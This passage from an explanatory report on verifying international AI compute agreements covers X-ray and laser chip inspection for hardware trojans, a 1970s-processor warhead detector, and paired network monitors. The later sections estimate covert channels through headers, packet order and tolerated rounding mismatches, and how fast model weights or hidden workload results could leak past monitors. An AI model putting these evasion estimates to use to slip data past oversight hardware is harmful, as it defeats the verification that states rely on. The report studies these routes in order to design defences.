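The result is a flat image in which all the layers overlap. To separate them, researchers rotate the sample, take hundreds of images from different angles and combine them into a three-dimensional image, as a hospital CT scanner does.

### Three Swiss results

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Intel Pentium G3260, 22 nm | Logic chip, 16 nm | Commercial computer chip |
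| Resolution | 14.6 nm | 18.9 nm | 4 nm |
| Width of the detailed scan | 10 µm | 40 µm | Under 5 µm |
| Scan time | About 23 hours for a similar sample | 60 hours | 40 hours |
| Preparation | Cut out a pillar | Polished the back of the whole chip | Cut out a pillar |

For the 2017 scan, the team bought the Pentium in a shop for about $50. The X-rays it used penetrate only about 30 micrometres, so they can't pass through a chip sideways. Instead, the team cut out a tiny pillar that it could X-ray from every side. Springer Nature Communities' *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging*, written by two of the researchers, acknowledges that preparing the sample was destructive, although the measurement itself was not. Inspectors also have to choose where to cut before they have seen anything.

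Laminography avoids the cutting by tilting the chip and rotating it about the axis perpendicular to its surface. If the beam meets the chip at 60 degrees from that axis, it passes through twice the chip's thickness, whichever way the chip is turned. In a chip 20 micrometres thick, that is 40 micrometres, compared with several millimetres from the side. But the beam never passes through the chip from some directions, and software can fill in only part of the missing information, so the image is less sharp through the chip's depth than across its surface.

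In *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (2019), Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues used this method on a whole chip, 2.5 millimetres on each side. They first scanned a square 300 micrometres wide at a resolution of 500 nanometres, which took 30 hours, and then zoomed in on a circle 40 micrometres across. The detailed scan showed the wiring down to the lowest layer. It required 2,872 images, each assembled from 485 diffraction patterns, about 1.4 million patterns in all.

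Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Scan*, also tested whether software could notice a discrepancy between the chip and its design. They replaced a small piece of the lowest wiring layer in the design file with a false pattern, much as the Bochum red team edited its layouts. The software found the mismatch, and the Bochum inspection would have missed this kind of change. But the test used an error they had planted in one small area of one layer, so it gives no detection or false-alarm rate to compare with Bochum's.

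The 2024 result came from finding out why the resolution had stayed near 15 nanometres for years. That was too coarse to show the transistors in modern chips, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). EPFL's *X-ray world record* reports that the researchers noticed shorter exposures gave sharper patterns and concluded that the beam was wobbling. A short exposure collects too few X-rays for a good image, so they took many at each spot, grouped those in which the beam had been in the same position and added each group together. For the 2024 scan, the team went back to cutting out a pillar.

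### How long a whole chip would take

The detailed scan in 2019 covered about 1,260 square micrometres in 60 hours. At that rate, a whole chip would take far too long.

| Area | 500 nm, 2019 rate | 19 nm, 2019 rate | 19 nm, 100 times faster | 19 nm, 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm² (a small verification chip) | 14 days | 5.4 years | 20 days | 5 hours |
| 1 cm² | 3.8 years | 545 years | 5.4 years | 20 days |
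| 8 cm² (an AI chip) | 30 years | 4,400 years | 44 years | 160 days |

On the 28-nanometre chip, the Bochum microscope was roughly 1,300 times faster than the X-ray scan. It imaged only one layer, but even a few dozen layers at that speed would take much less time.

Scanning only part of the chip would help if the inspectors knew where to look. A randomly placed circle 40 micrometres wide has about a one in 800 chance of including a particular altered gate on a chip of one square millimetre. The inspectors can't find the gate in the 500-nanometre overview, because a gate in a modern chip is hardly bigger than the smallest detail the overview shows. They could instead scan the security module. If it had a million cells packed as densely as those in Bochum's 28-nanometre chip, the scan would take 3.6 years at the 2019 rate and 13 days at a hundred times that rate.

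A flat image is much quicker. *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy for Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe, 2021) describes one that covered 500 by 290 micrometres of a 110-nanometre chip in 70 minutes, at a resolution of 40 nanometres. At that rate, a square millimetre would take about eight hours. Inspectors with the agreed layout could calculate what the flat image should look like and check for differences. Small changes might be hard to see among so many overlapping wires, and the Swiss team has not reported trying this as a trojan test.

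### What the upgraded synchrotron can change

The 10,000-fold improvement in the last column is the PSI team's estimate of what is possible. *Chip Scan* attributes a factor of 100 to brighter synchrotrons, ten to letting through a wider range of X-ray wavelengths and ten to better focusing optics. The team doesn't expect scans to speed up by the full amount. It predicts that the extra X-rays would allow a scan of one square millimetre at 50 nanometres in under 30 hours, while the table gives five hours for a sharper image. A brighter beam doesn't shorten the time it takes to move the chip and read the detector.

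The Swiss Light Source has since had a major upgrade. According to AlphaGalileo's *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach*, a Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) press release from late 2025, the beamline where the team works should get up to 100 times as many coherent X-rays. In July 2025, it received its first X-rays since the upgrade. Holler (2026), in *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS*, describes entirely new optics there and a fast shutter to cope with the more powerful beam. But PSI reports on the beamline's web page that it had to postpone installing mirrors and has not yet established the beamline's performance, so the 100-fold gain is still a forecast.

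More X-rays don't increase the depth over which the image stays sharp. This depth shrinks with the square of the resolution, so going from 15 to 4 nanometres makes it about 14 times shallower. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, report a calculation that extends it at least tenfold, but they say such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. One of their plans is to use the flat, layered structure of chips to take fewer measurements.

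The US intelligence research agency IARPA set a similar goal in its RAVEN programme, which aimed to image every layer of one square centimetre of a 10-nanometre chip within 25 days. That would be about 8,000 times as fast as the 2019 scan.

### X-ray machines that fit in a laboratory

A state without a synchrotron, or one that doesn't want to take a disputed chip to somebody else's, would need a smaller machine. Commercial ones typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*. Their own machine, at NIST, does better by making the X-rays almost inside the chip. An electron microscope fires its beam at a thin layer of platinum on the chip's back, and a spot less than 100 nanometres wide gives off X-rays. These spread out as they pass through the circuit and cast a shadow on a detector.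 The magnification is

*M* = (distance from source to detector) / (distance from source to circuit) = 256 mm / 10.26 µm ≈ 25,000.

With a new detector, the machine imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours, about 20 times faster than before. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, enough to see wires 160 nanometres wide. Fonseca and colleagues found that less than two hours of data would have given a similar image. At that speed, imaging one square millimetre would take just under eight months.

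The preparation is harsher than for the Swiss laminography. The NIST group ground the chip down to six layers of circuitry and less than nine micrometres of silicon. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022), which describes an earlier detector for this approach, acknowledges that the chip stops working during preparation. It still calls the method non-destructive because researchers can repeat the measurement.

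Being able to repeat the measurement is valuable for a treaty. If one state finds an extra circuit, the other can scan the same chip on its own equipment, which would be impossible if the layers had been polished away. Ideally, a verifier would scan the chip that goes into the data centre, but none of these results shows that a chip can return to service after a detailed scan.

### Radiation damage and invisible dopants

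The researchers in the 2019 experiment altered even the whole chip, polishing its silicon down to 20 micrometres. A chip that thin may still work, but it is fragile and would need new packaging before anyone could install it.

The X-rays can also harm the chip. They knock electrons loose in the insulation around the transistors, and the charge left behind can change the voltage at which a transistor switches. Sharper images need much larger doses. The PSI team forecast that 10,000 times as many X-rays would improve the resolution from 19 to 2 nanometres. That fits a rule in which the dose rises with the fourth power of the sharpness, since (19/2)<sup>4</sup> is about 8,100. Large doses can also deform the chip. Software can correct the image for small deformations, but it can't repair the transistors. Until someone has tested scanned chips thoroughly, inspectors should treat them as samples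 and keep them out of service.

X-ray images show metal wiring well because copper affects the beam much more than silicon does. Dopants are harder to see, since even heavily doped silicon contains only a few foreign atoms per thousand. A detailed scan could therefore miss Becker's altered random number generator. *Chip Scan* suggests looking for X-ray fluorescence in the same microscope. Atoms struck by the beam give off X-rays whose energy depends on the element, which could show where the dopants are. Boron, the usual dopant in p-type silicon, would be difficult to detect this way because its X-rays have so little energy that a micrometre of silicon absorbs nearly all of them. Inspectors might have to infer p-type silicon from the absence of n-type dopants.

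### Whether anyone can image an advanced chip intact

These results do not yet overturn the doubts of Harack and colleagues about imaging a whole advanced chip intact. The Swiss team has seen details of 4 nanometres in a commercial chip, so resolution is no longer the main obstacle. But detailed images cover only tiny areas, and the sharpest ones still come from pillars cut out of the chip.

Their conclusion might not hold for a single chip if scanning became 10,000 times faster, because one AI chip would then take about 160 days. But scanning 299 chips, the sample size in the earlier calculation, would still take one beamline 131 years. X-rays are therefore a poor way to find a few altered chips among thousands, even on optimistic assumptions.

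Older chips are better suited to this technique. Courtland's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs* quotes an outside expert who thought it would be most useful for chips with larger features, including many in military and space equipment, because inspectors could compare the whole chip with its design and look for extra circuitry. The traffic-hashing chip could be made on an older process with larger features. With 100 times the X-rays, scanning a one-square-millimetre version would take up to three weeks at 19 nanometres, and less at the coarser resolution that an older process allows.

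The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommends concentrating the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Beam time is so scarce that states would have little choice but to do this. Vendors may also object to X-rays on commercial grounds, since Levi and Aeppli found that their images revealed much about how different companies make chips.

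### Infrared light through the back of the chip

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an infrared-sensitive camera can image a chip's circuitry through the back of the silicon without removing any material, if the package leaves that side exposed. Andrew Huang, who helped build the Novena laptop, developed IRIS (infra-red, in-situ inspection), a method for doing this on a desk while the chip is still on its circuit board.

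The camera's light, with a wavelength of about 1 micrometre, can't resolve details much smaller than half a micrometre, and simple lenses do worse. The average cell on Bochum's 28-nanometre chip covers 0.65 square micrometres, so a swapped gate would be invisible. An inspector could still recognise the large blocks of memory and logic, and notice a new block or a chip of the wrong size. The first Illinois circuit, with 959 gates, would cover a square about 25 micrometres wide at that density. It might show up if it stood alone, but probably not if the foundry scattered its gates among the chip's other gates.

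IRIS is more useful for checking that nobody has swapped the chip. Inspectors could photograph the traffic-hashing chip when they install it and again at every visit. An attacker would then need a substitute with the same visible structure, which rules out most ordinary chips but not an altered copy from the same foundry.

**Laser logic state imaging** shows in more detail what the circuits are doing. The inspectors stop the chip's clock, vary its supply voltage slightly at a known frequency, and scan a laser across the back of the chip. The reflected light varies at the same frequency where a transistor is switched on, and hardly varies where one is off. This produces a map of the ones and zeros in the circuit when the clock stopped.

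A dormant trojan's transistors are also either on or off, so they can appear on this map without anyone triggering them. In 2021 Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik used the method to find small dormant changes in the configurations of 28-nanometre FPGAs. Inspectors need to know what the map should look like, from either the design or a clean chip. The laser also blurs neighbouring transistors together, which makes a small change in a dense custom chip harder to detect than one in an FPGA's regular structure.

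### When tamper protection blocks the inspectors

The same laser can read a signing key from the registers that hold it, so a verification chip needs protection against attacks through its back. Chip companies have started to add this protection. In November, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD was building backside protection into its silicon.

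Such protection could shut out inspectors as well as attackers, depending on how it works. A layer that blocks infrared light would stop both IRIS and laser imaging. X-rays would pass through a thin opaque layer, but the Swiss and NIST methods first require thinning the silicon from behind, which would remove the layer or set off any sensor in it. A sensor that only erases keys would do no harm to a sample that has none. If the sensor permanently disables the chip, inspectors can still take X-ray images but can't do any test that needs the chip to run.

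If the vendor supplied unprotected samples for inspection, the inspectors would be examining a different product from the one in the data centre. A hostile vendor could leave the trojan out of the unprotected version, or hide it in the protective layer's circuitry. The inspectors should therefore choose protected chips at random and remove the protection themselves.

If the designers can add the protection last, both sides could inspect the bare chip with infrared light and lasers, then watch technicians apply an opaque coating before the chip generates its key. The inspectors would then have seen the chip that goes into service. This wouldn't work for a layer that the foundry builds into the silicon, but the parties could put the protection in the sealed enclosure instead. To inspect the chip again, they could erase the key and then open the enclosure together.

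## Devices simple enough to check: a 1970s processor for warhead inspection and paired network monitors

Nearly every inspection method described so far works better on a small, old chip than on an AI chip. Designers can exploit this by shrinking a system's trusted computing base, which is everything that must work as intended for the system's guarantee to hold. They make the guarantee depend on a part that both sides can examine completely, and use that part to check faster hardware that neither side has to trust. Researchers have tried this for nuclear inspections and proposed it for AI data centres.

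### A radiation detector built around the 6502

Inspectors may one day have to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real nuclear warhead. Measuring its gamma radiation would help, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets about its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and displays only "pass" or "fail". The host country must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it. Thirty years of research had not produced a device that satisfied both.

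Most earlier devices used fairly modern processors, and one ran Linux at 866 megahertz. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) instead used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its MOS 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, runs at 1 megahertz and has 4,237 transistors. Of these, 1,019 are pull-up transistors. Chips of this type have roughly one pull-up transistor per logic gate, so the 6502 has about a thousand gates. Adding the first circuit in the Illinois processor, which has 959 gates, would nearly double that number.

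The detector contains a crystal that flashes when a gamma ray hits it, more brightly for rays of higher energy. A converter sorts the flashes into 256 levels, and the 6502 counts how many fall into each. The inspectors first measure a reference warhead and store its counts as a template. When they measure another object, the software records 262,144 flashes, merges the levels into 12 bands and calculates

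*χ*² = Σ (*M*<sub>*i*</sub> − *T*<sub>*i*</sub>)² / *T*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *M*<sub>*i*</sub> is the new count in band *i* and *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is the template's. If the objects differ only by chance, each band adds about 1, for a total of about 12. Kütt and Glaser set the pass mark at 100, which they call arbitrary. An average band holds about 22,000 counts, so a change of roughly 7% in a single band would fail an object.

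The device was tested on a mock warhead containing weak laboratory sources. Cobalt-60 represented the genuine warhead, and the same cobalt with a little caesium-137 added represented a fake. The scores from 150 measurements of each were clearly separate, so the error rate for this pair of objects is probably below 2%. Nobody has tried the device on a real warhead.

With the old processor, the device recorded essentially the same spectrum as a modern detector, because the crystal limits how sharp the spectrum can be. At the 2,000 flashes a second expected in an inspection, a measurement takes two to three minutes.

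### An old design on a new chip

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust the 6502. Such a slow processor has little capacity to spare for hidden software, and nobody in the 1970s could have planted a backdoor for a device designed forty years later. The first reason is much weaker, because a hidden switch needs only a few bytes of code or a gate or two to turn on the green light.

The 6502 is also unusually well documented. Enthusiasts photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. The inspection program is about 4,000 bytes long, perhaps 2,000 instructions. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a reviewer could check it in 13 hours, compared with 37 years for the firmware of a server's management controller.

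However, the argument from age applies only to the design, and an inspector also has to trust the particular chip. A company still makes 6502s, so a new one could come from people who know it will be used to inspect warheads. A forger could also put a modern chip in an old package. At the density of the 28-nanometre chip that the Bochum team examined, a 6502's area would hold about 25 million cells, enough for a copy of the processor and a very large trojan. The forgery would pass every logic test until someone triggered the trojan.

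Opening the package would expose this forgery, because the 6502's features are about 8 micrometres wide and clearly visible under an ordinary microscope. A forger with an old production line could make a less detectable forgery by copying the chip faithfully and changing only some dopants. Inspectors would then need an electron microscope, as in the dopant experiments described earlier, but would have only 4,237 transistors to check.

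Kütt and Glaser left authenticating individual chips to future work, but suggested X-ray microscopy or proof of a chip's age. Commercial X-ray machines can resolve features of this size, but chips of that period have aluminium wiring, which is much harder than copper to distinguish from silicon. Buying at random may be more practical. Manufacturers may have made as many as ten billion 6502s, so the two sides could buy old computers from private sellers in several countries and draw lots to choose which one to use. Neither side should supply the chips alone. As Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) points out, a host who builds the machine and controls the room can make it show a green light on demand.

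The prototype's trusted computing base also includes the Apple's other chips and built-in software, a commercial high-voltage module and the converter. A rigged converter could report fake flashes that matched the template. Kütt and Glaser propose a simpler, single-purpose computer and are considering putting the program and template on punched cards, so that people can see what is stored.

A 6502 might also suit a verification device that does little computation, such as one that reports on a seal. It would be a poor place to keep a signing key for years in the prover's building, because features that are easy to inspect also make secrets easier to read. And it is far too slow to hash a data centre's traffic.

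### Two sets of chips on the same cable

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that needs fast chips, so they avoid having any chip that both sides must trust. Each side supplies chips it trusts and uses them to check the other side's.

This works because light is easy to copy. A simple optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together so part of the light in one leaks into the other. It has no transistors or firmware, and an inspector can examine it with a microscope. An optical isolator lets light pass in only one direction, so a chip that receives a copy can't send anything back.

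The gateway sits inside the data centre, just after the point where equipment removes the encryption used on the outside network. It handles outgoing traffic in five steps:

1. Before the traffic arrives, the two sides produce a supply of shared random numbers by a coin-flip protocol, in which each commits to its share before seeing the other's.
2. A device called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely. It fills padding with zeros, and uses the shared random numbers for values that outsiders must not be able to predict.
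3. The warden holds the packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. The verifier's chip hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes along a separate fibre.
5. A chip belonging to the prover receives the hashes and retransmits them with its own timing. They then go to the verifier.

Splitters between the steps let each side check the other. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so if the verifier's chip sent out any of the data, the result would not match. The verifier's chip compares the retransmitted hashes with the ones it sent. Both sides can also confirm that the warden used the agreed random numbers, so it doesn't matter who built the warden.

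The headers need cleaning because even a trivial choice can carry a message. Every connection has a port number, for example, and someone who chooses between ports 5000 and 5001 can send one hidden bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The warden replaces the port numbers and keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right program.

Packets released on a schedule can still carry hidden data in their order. Ten packets from ten different connections can leave in 3.6 million orders, enough to encode 21 bits. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix the order of the connections and the number of packets each sends in a given period.

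Retransmission also removes signals hidden in the light itself. A rigged transmitter could vary the light's colour or polarisation in a way the other side's receiver doesn't measure. The retransmitting chip turns the light into electrical bits and produces fresh light from them, so the variation is lost.

The prover also has reason to worry that the hashes could reveal its AI's answers. AI services often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the gateway hashed each token separately, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess up to about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. Hashing 100 packets together would make guessing infeasible.

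### What can still get in or out

The gateway does not stop covert inputs, because a prompt can contain almost anything, including coded instructions for a forbidden computation. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* explains that the device could in principle rewrite prompts without changing their meaning, but that this would be difficult to do in real time without spoiling the service. The prover could therefore start a hidden workload, and the gateway would limit only its output.

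How much that matters depends on the size of the result. A prover could send out about 1,000 bits a day without exceeding the normal failure rate by interrupting answers at chosen points and blaming faulty hardware. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take more than 20 million years to send. But the prover would need to send only one bit if the hidden computation answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a weapon design would work.

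The AI's own answers are a much larger gap. When the verifier reruns a declared computation, small rounding differences can change some of the tokens, so the verifier has to tolerate a few mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could use these allowed mismatches to hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable, which is already possible if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same.

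*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring this leak. The verifier checks how well a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. If the computation gave a token a probability of *p*, the token carries about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits that the computation doesn't explain. A token with a probability of 93% carries about 0.1 bits.

Rerunning the work takes powerful AI hardware, which the verifier may not trust either. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests having a small trusted device control the fast accelerator. The small device passes on the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised accelerator can't simply copy it. The small device then compares the two answers itself.

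This precaution fails if the same trojan is in both the prover's AI chips and the chip that reruns the work. A backdoor split between a model and a chip, like those described earlier, would change both answers in the same way. Another supplier's hardware would not share the trojan, but it rounds differently, so the comparison would again need a tolerance that the prover can exploit. Cankaya mentions work that gets identical results from several Nvidia GPUs by controlling the order of the arithmetic, but those GPUs all come from one vendor.

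The verifier also depends entirely on its own hashing chip. If the prover's agents have put a trojan in that chip, the trojan can leave traffic out of the hashes, and the only other party checking them is the prover. Cankaya treats a chip as untrustworthy, even after inspection, unless the state relying on it made it domestically. Few states could make a fast network chip themselves, although more could make a simple one with an old process.

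Finally, the gateway has to be the only way data can leave the building. Radio signals, power lines and even heat can carry data, so the building needs guards and sensors for as long as the agreement lasts.

### From simulation towards hardware

Cankaya and colleagues tested the gateway only in simulation. Their Python program handled about 39 megabits a second, but they estimate that 100,000 GPUs could send out about 40 gigabytes a second, about 8,000 times as much. Python is slow, so this is weak evidence of what hardware could do. Many of the gateway's components already exist. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 FPGA devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network, and researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable network switch.

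The closest thing to a newer prototype is an experiment in Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, which used an ordinary 32-core server to hash data arriving from a 400-gigabit network card. The experiment did not include splitters or chips from a second side. The server kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but not when they were 64 bytes. Amodo Design plans to try an FPGA next, because an agreement might cover more than 10,000 links and a server for each would take up too much space.

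The functions that kept up with 1,500-byte packets, AES-GMAC and SipHash, use a secret key, and neither is meant to be safe against someone who knows it. AMD's microcode flaw came from relying on a similar function. In the paired design, the prover has to recalculate the hashes and so would need the key, which could let it construct false traffic with the right hashes. The verifier could reveal the key later, but then the prover couldn't check the hashes as they left. BLAKE3, the only unkeyed hash in the experiment, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. Hashing packets in groups should help, because BLAKE3 is faster on long inputs.

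| Device | Speed | Time to process one second of traffic on a 100-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| 6502, if it could hash a byte per clock cycle | 8 megabits/s | 3.5 hours |
| Python simulation of the gateway | 39 megabits/s | 43 minutes |
| One SHA-3 hashing circuit on an FPGA | 34 gigabits/s | 3 seconds |
| Twelve such circuits | 410 gigabits/s | 0.24 seconds |
| Amodo Design's server, with long packets | 400 gigabits/s | 0.25 seconds |

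The first row is too favorable to the 6502, because a real one needs many clock cycles per byte. The FPGA figures are estimates by Cankaya and colleagues, who calculate that twelve circuits would fill about 13% of a chip costing around $4,000.

A circuit that only computes hashes can be both small and fast, and inspectors can prove its design correct. The server is about as fast as the twelve circuits, but its trusted computing base includes an operating system and a processor from one of the AMD generations with the microcode flaw. An FPGA is also a large, modern chip, even if the hashing uses little of it. A purpose-built chip made with an older process would be easier to examine, though it might need more circuits in parallel to reach the same speed.

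### Splitting a key among suppliers

A verifier that doubts its own hashing chip can connect several chips from different suppliers to the same splitter and compare their results. Each extra copy weakens the light, and it is still uncertain how well splitting works on the fastest links. Cankaya proposes rerunning the computations on at least three sets of hardware, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Nothing leaves the room unless all three agree, so a false result would get out only if all three were compromised.

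Comparison protects a result, but it can't keep a key secret, because any chip that holds the key can leak it. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) solves this by dividing the key among the chips. Each chip generates its own secret number *a*<sub>*i*</sub>. The private key, *a*, is the sum of these numbers, but no chip ever calculates it.

To sign a message, chip *i* also chooses a nonce *k*<sub>*i*</sub>. Let *e* be a hash of the message and the chips' combined public nonce. In the Schnorr signature scheme, each chip can then return

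*v*<sub>*i*</sub> = *k*<sub>*i*</sub> + *ea*<sub>*i*</sub>,

and the sum of these values is

*v* = *k* + *ea*,

where *k* is the sum of the nonces. This is the signature that a single chip with the whole key would have produced. A trojan can leak its own chip's share, but the attacker learns nothing useful without the others. In the scheme described earlier, in which both sides contribute to a key, the finished chip still held all of it.

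Mavroudis and colleagues built a board with 120 smart-card chips. A signature took about half a second however many chips shared the key, because the chips worked in parallel. With the chips divided into 40 groups of three, the board made 77 signatures a second. Each extra chip added about 90 milliseconds to the time needed to generate a key. These limits on speed would not matter for a device that signs one report a day.

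If each chip has an independent probability *p* of being compromised, the chance that all *n* are compromised is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 10%, using three chips reduces the risk to 0.1%. But if there is also a 5% chance that one government secretly controls all of the suppliers, the risk is 5.1% with three chips and 5.0% with ten, so adding more chips hardly helps. Crypto AG's customers faced this problem because the CIA owned both Crypto AG and one of its Swiss competitors.

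The chips must also have independent designs. Mavroudis and colleagues note that if one company designed them all, the scheme would protect only against tampering at the factories. The scheme also requires trust in the developer who writes the program for every chip, so rival states would have to divide that job or check the work jointly.

Splitting a key among several chips makes a shutdown easier, because any one chip can stop the device if every chip has to take part. If any *k* of *t* chips are enough, the key stays secret even if *k* − 1 chips leak their shares, and the device keeps working even if *t* − *k* chips fail. A device that needs three of its five chips can withstand two leaks and two failures.

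The scheme also doesn't ensure that the signed report is true. A dishonest computer that is allowed to request signatures can't extract the key, but it can have the chips sign a false report. To replace the traffic-hashing chip, each signing chip would have to calculate the hashes itself or check them against an independent source.

### The case for trusted advanced hardware

Cankaya thinks researchers should give much lower priority to AI chips that two rival states could both trust, and cites a review that found no accepted way to prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues instead that states could come to trust such hardware, given enough time. The report comes from the research programme behind FlexHEG, the sealed guarantee processor described at the start.

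The best reason to want a guarantee processor is that it can act before a rule is broken. It could refuse to run a forbidden computation, while a network monitor only records evidence for a later check. It could also catch a hidden workload whose answer is a single bit, because it would be next to the computation rather than at the edge of the building. It could travel with the chip, so it might work in small data centres where permanent guards would cost too much.

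Aarne and Petrie accept that existing commercial security chips would probably not be good enough. They suggest starting from open designs or having rival states design the parts together and justify each choice. If the states can't cooperate that closely, each of two blocs could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every output would have to pass through both, and the device would lock if they disagreed. In their example, this duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

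This resembles the paired monitor, but a disagreement has worse consequences because either bloc could disable the other's AI chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. The circuit that compares the two outputs also needs protection that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie propose nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

They would also station inspectors from each bloc in the factories, send chips to randomly chosen testers and give customers a random selection of finished devices. Inspectors would test about one device in a thousand thoroughly and examine at least some of those under a microscope. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time.

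The report acknowledges that a thief might need only one compromised device to get a powerful model out. Checking a sample of devices would almost certainly miss it. Random distribution would make it harder to get that device to a chosen data centre, but less so if the prover's companies are among the largest customers. Paired monitors have an advantage because a site needs few enough of them for both sides to examine each one closely.

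Monitors would also be faster to deploy. Cankaya wants a system that states can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the hardware's cost. New AI chips take years to develop, and chips already in use would need retrofitting or separate supervision. A state that expects an agreement to last for decades might reasonably use monitors while it develops the guarantee processors.

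In both approaches, the guarantee processor can be much simpler than the AI chip, so its designers could use an older process that inspectors can image, but it would then struggle to keep up with the AI chip. An Nvidia H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes a second to and from its memory. Hashing all of that data would take almost 800 of the SHA-3 circuits in the table for each AI chip. A simpler processor would have to check samples of the data or rely on the AI chip's own record of its work. Relying on that record would put the AI chip back in the trusted computing base.
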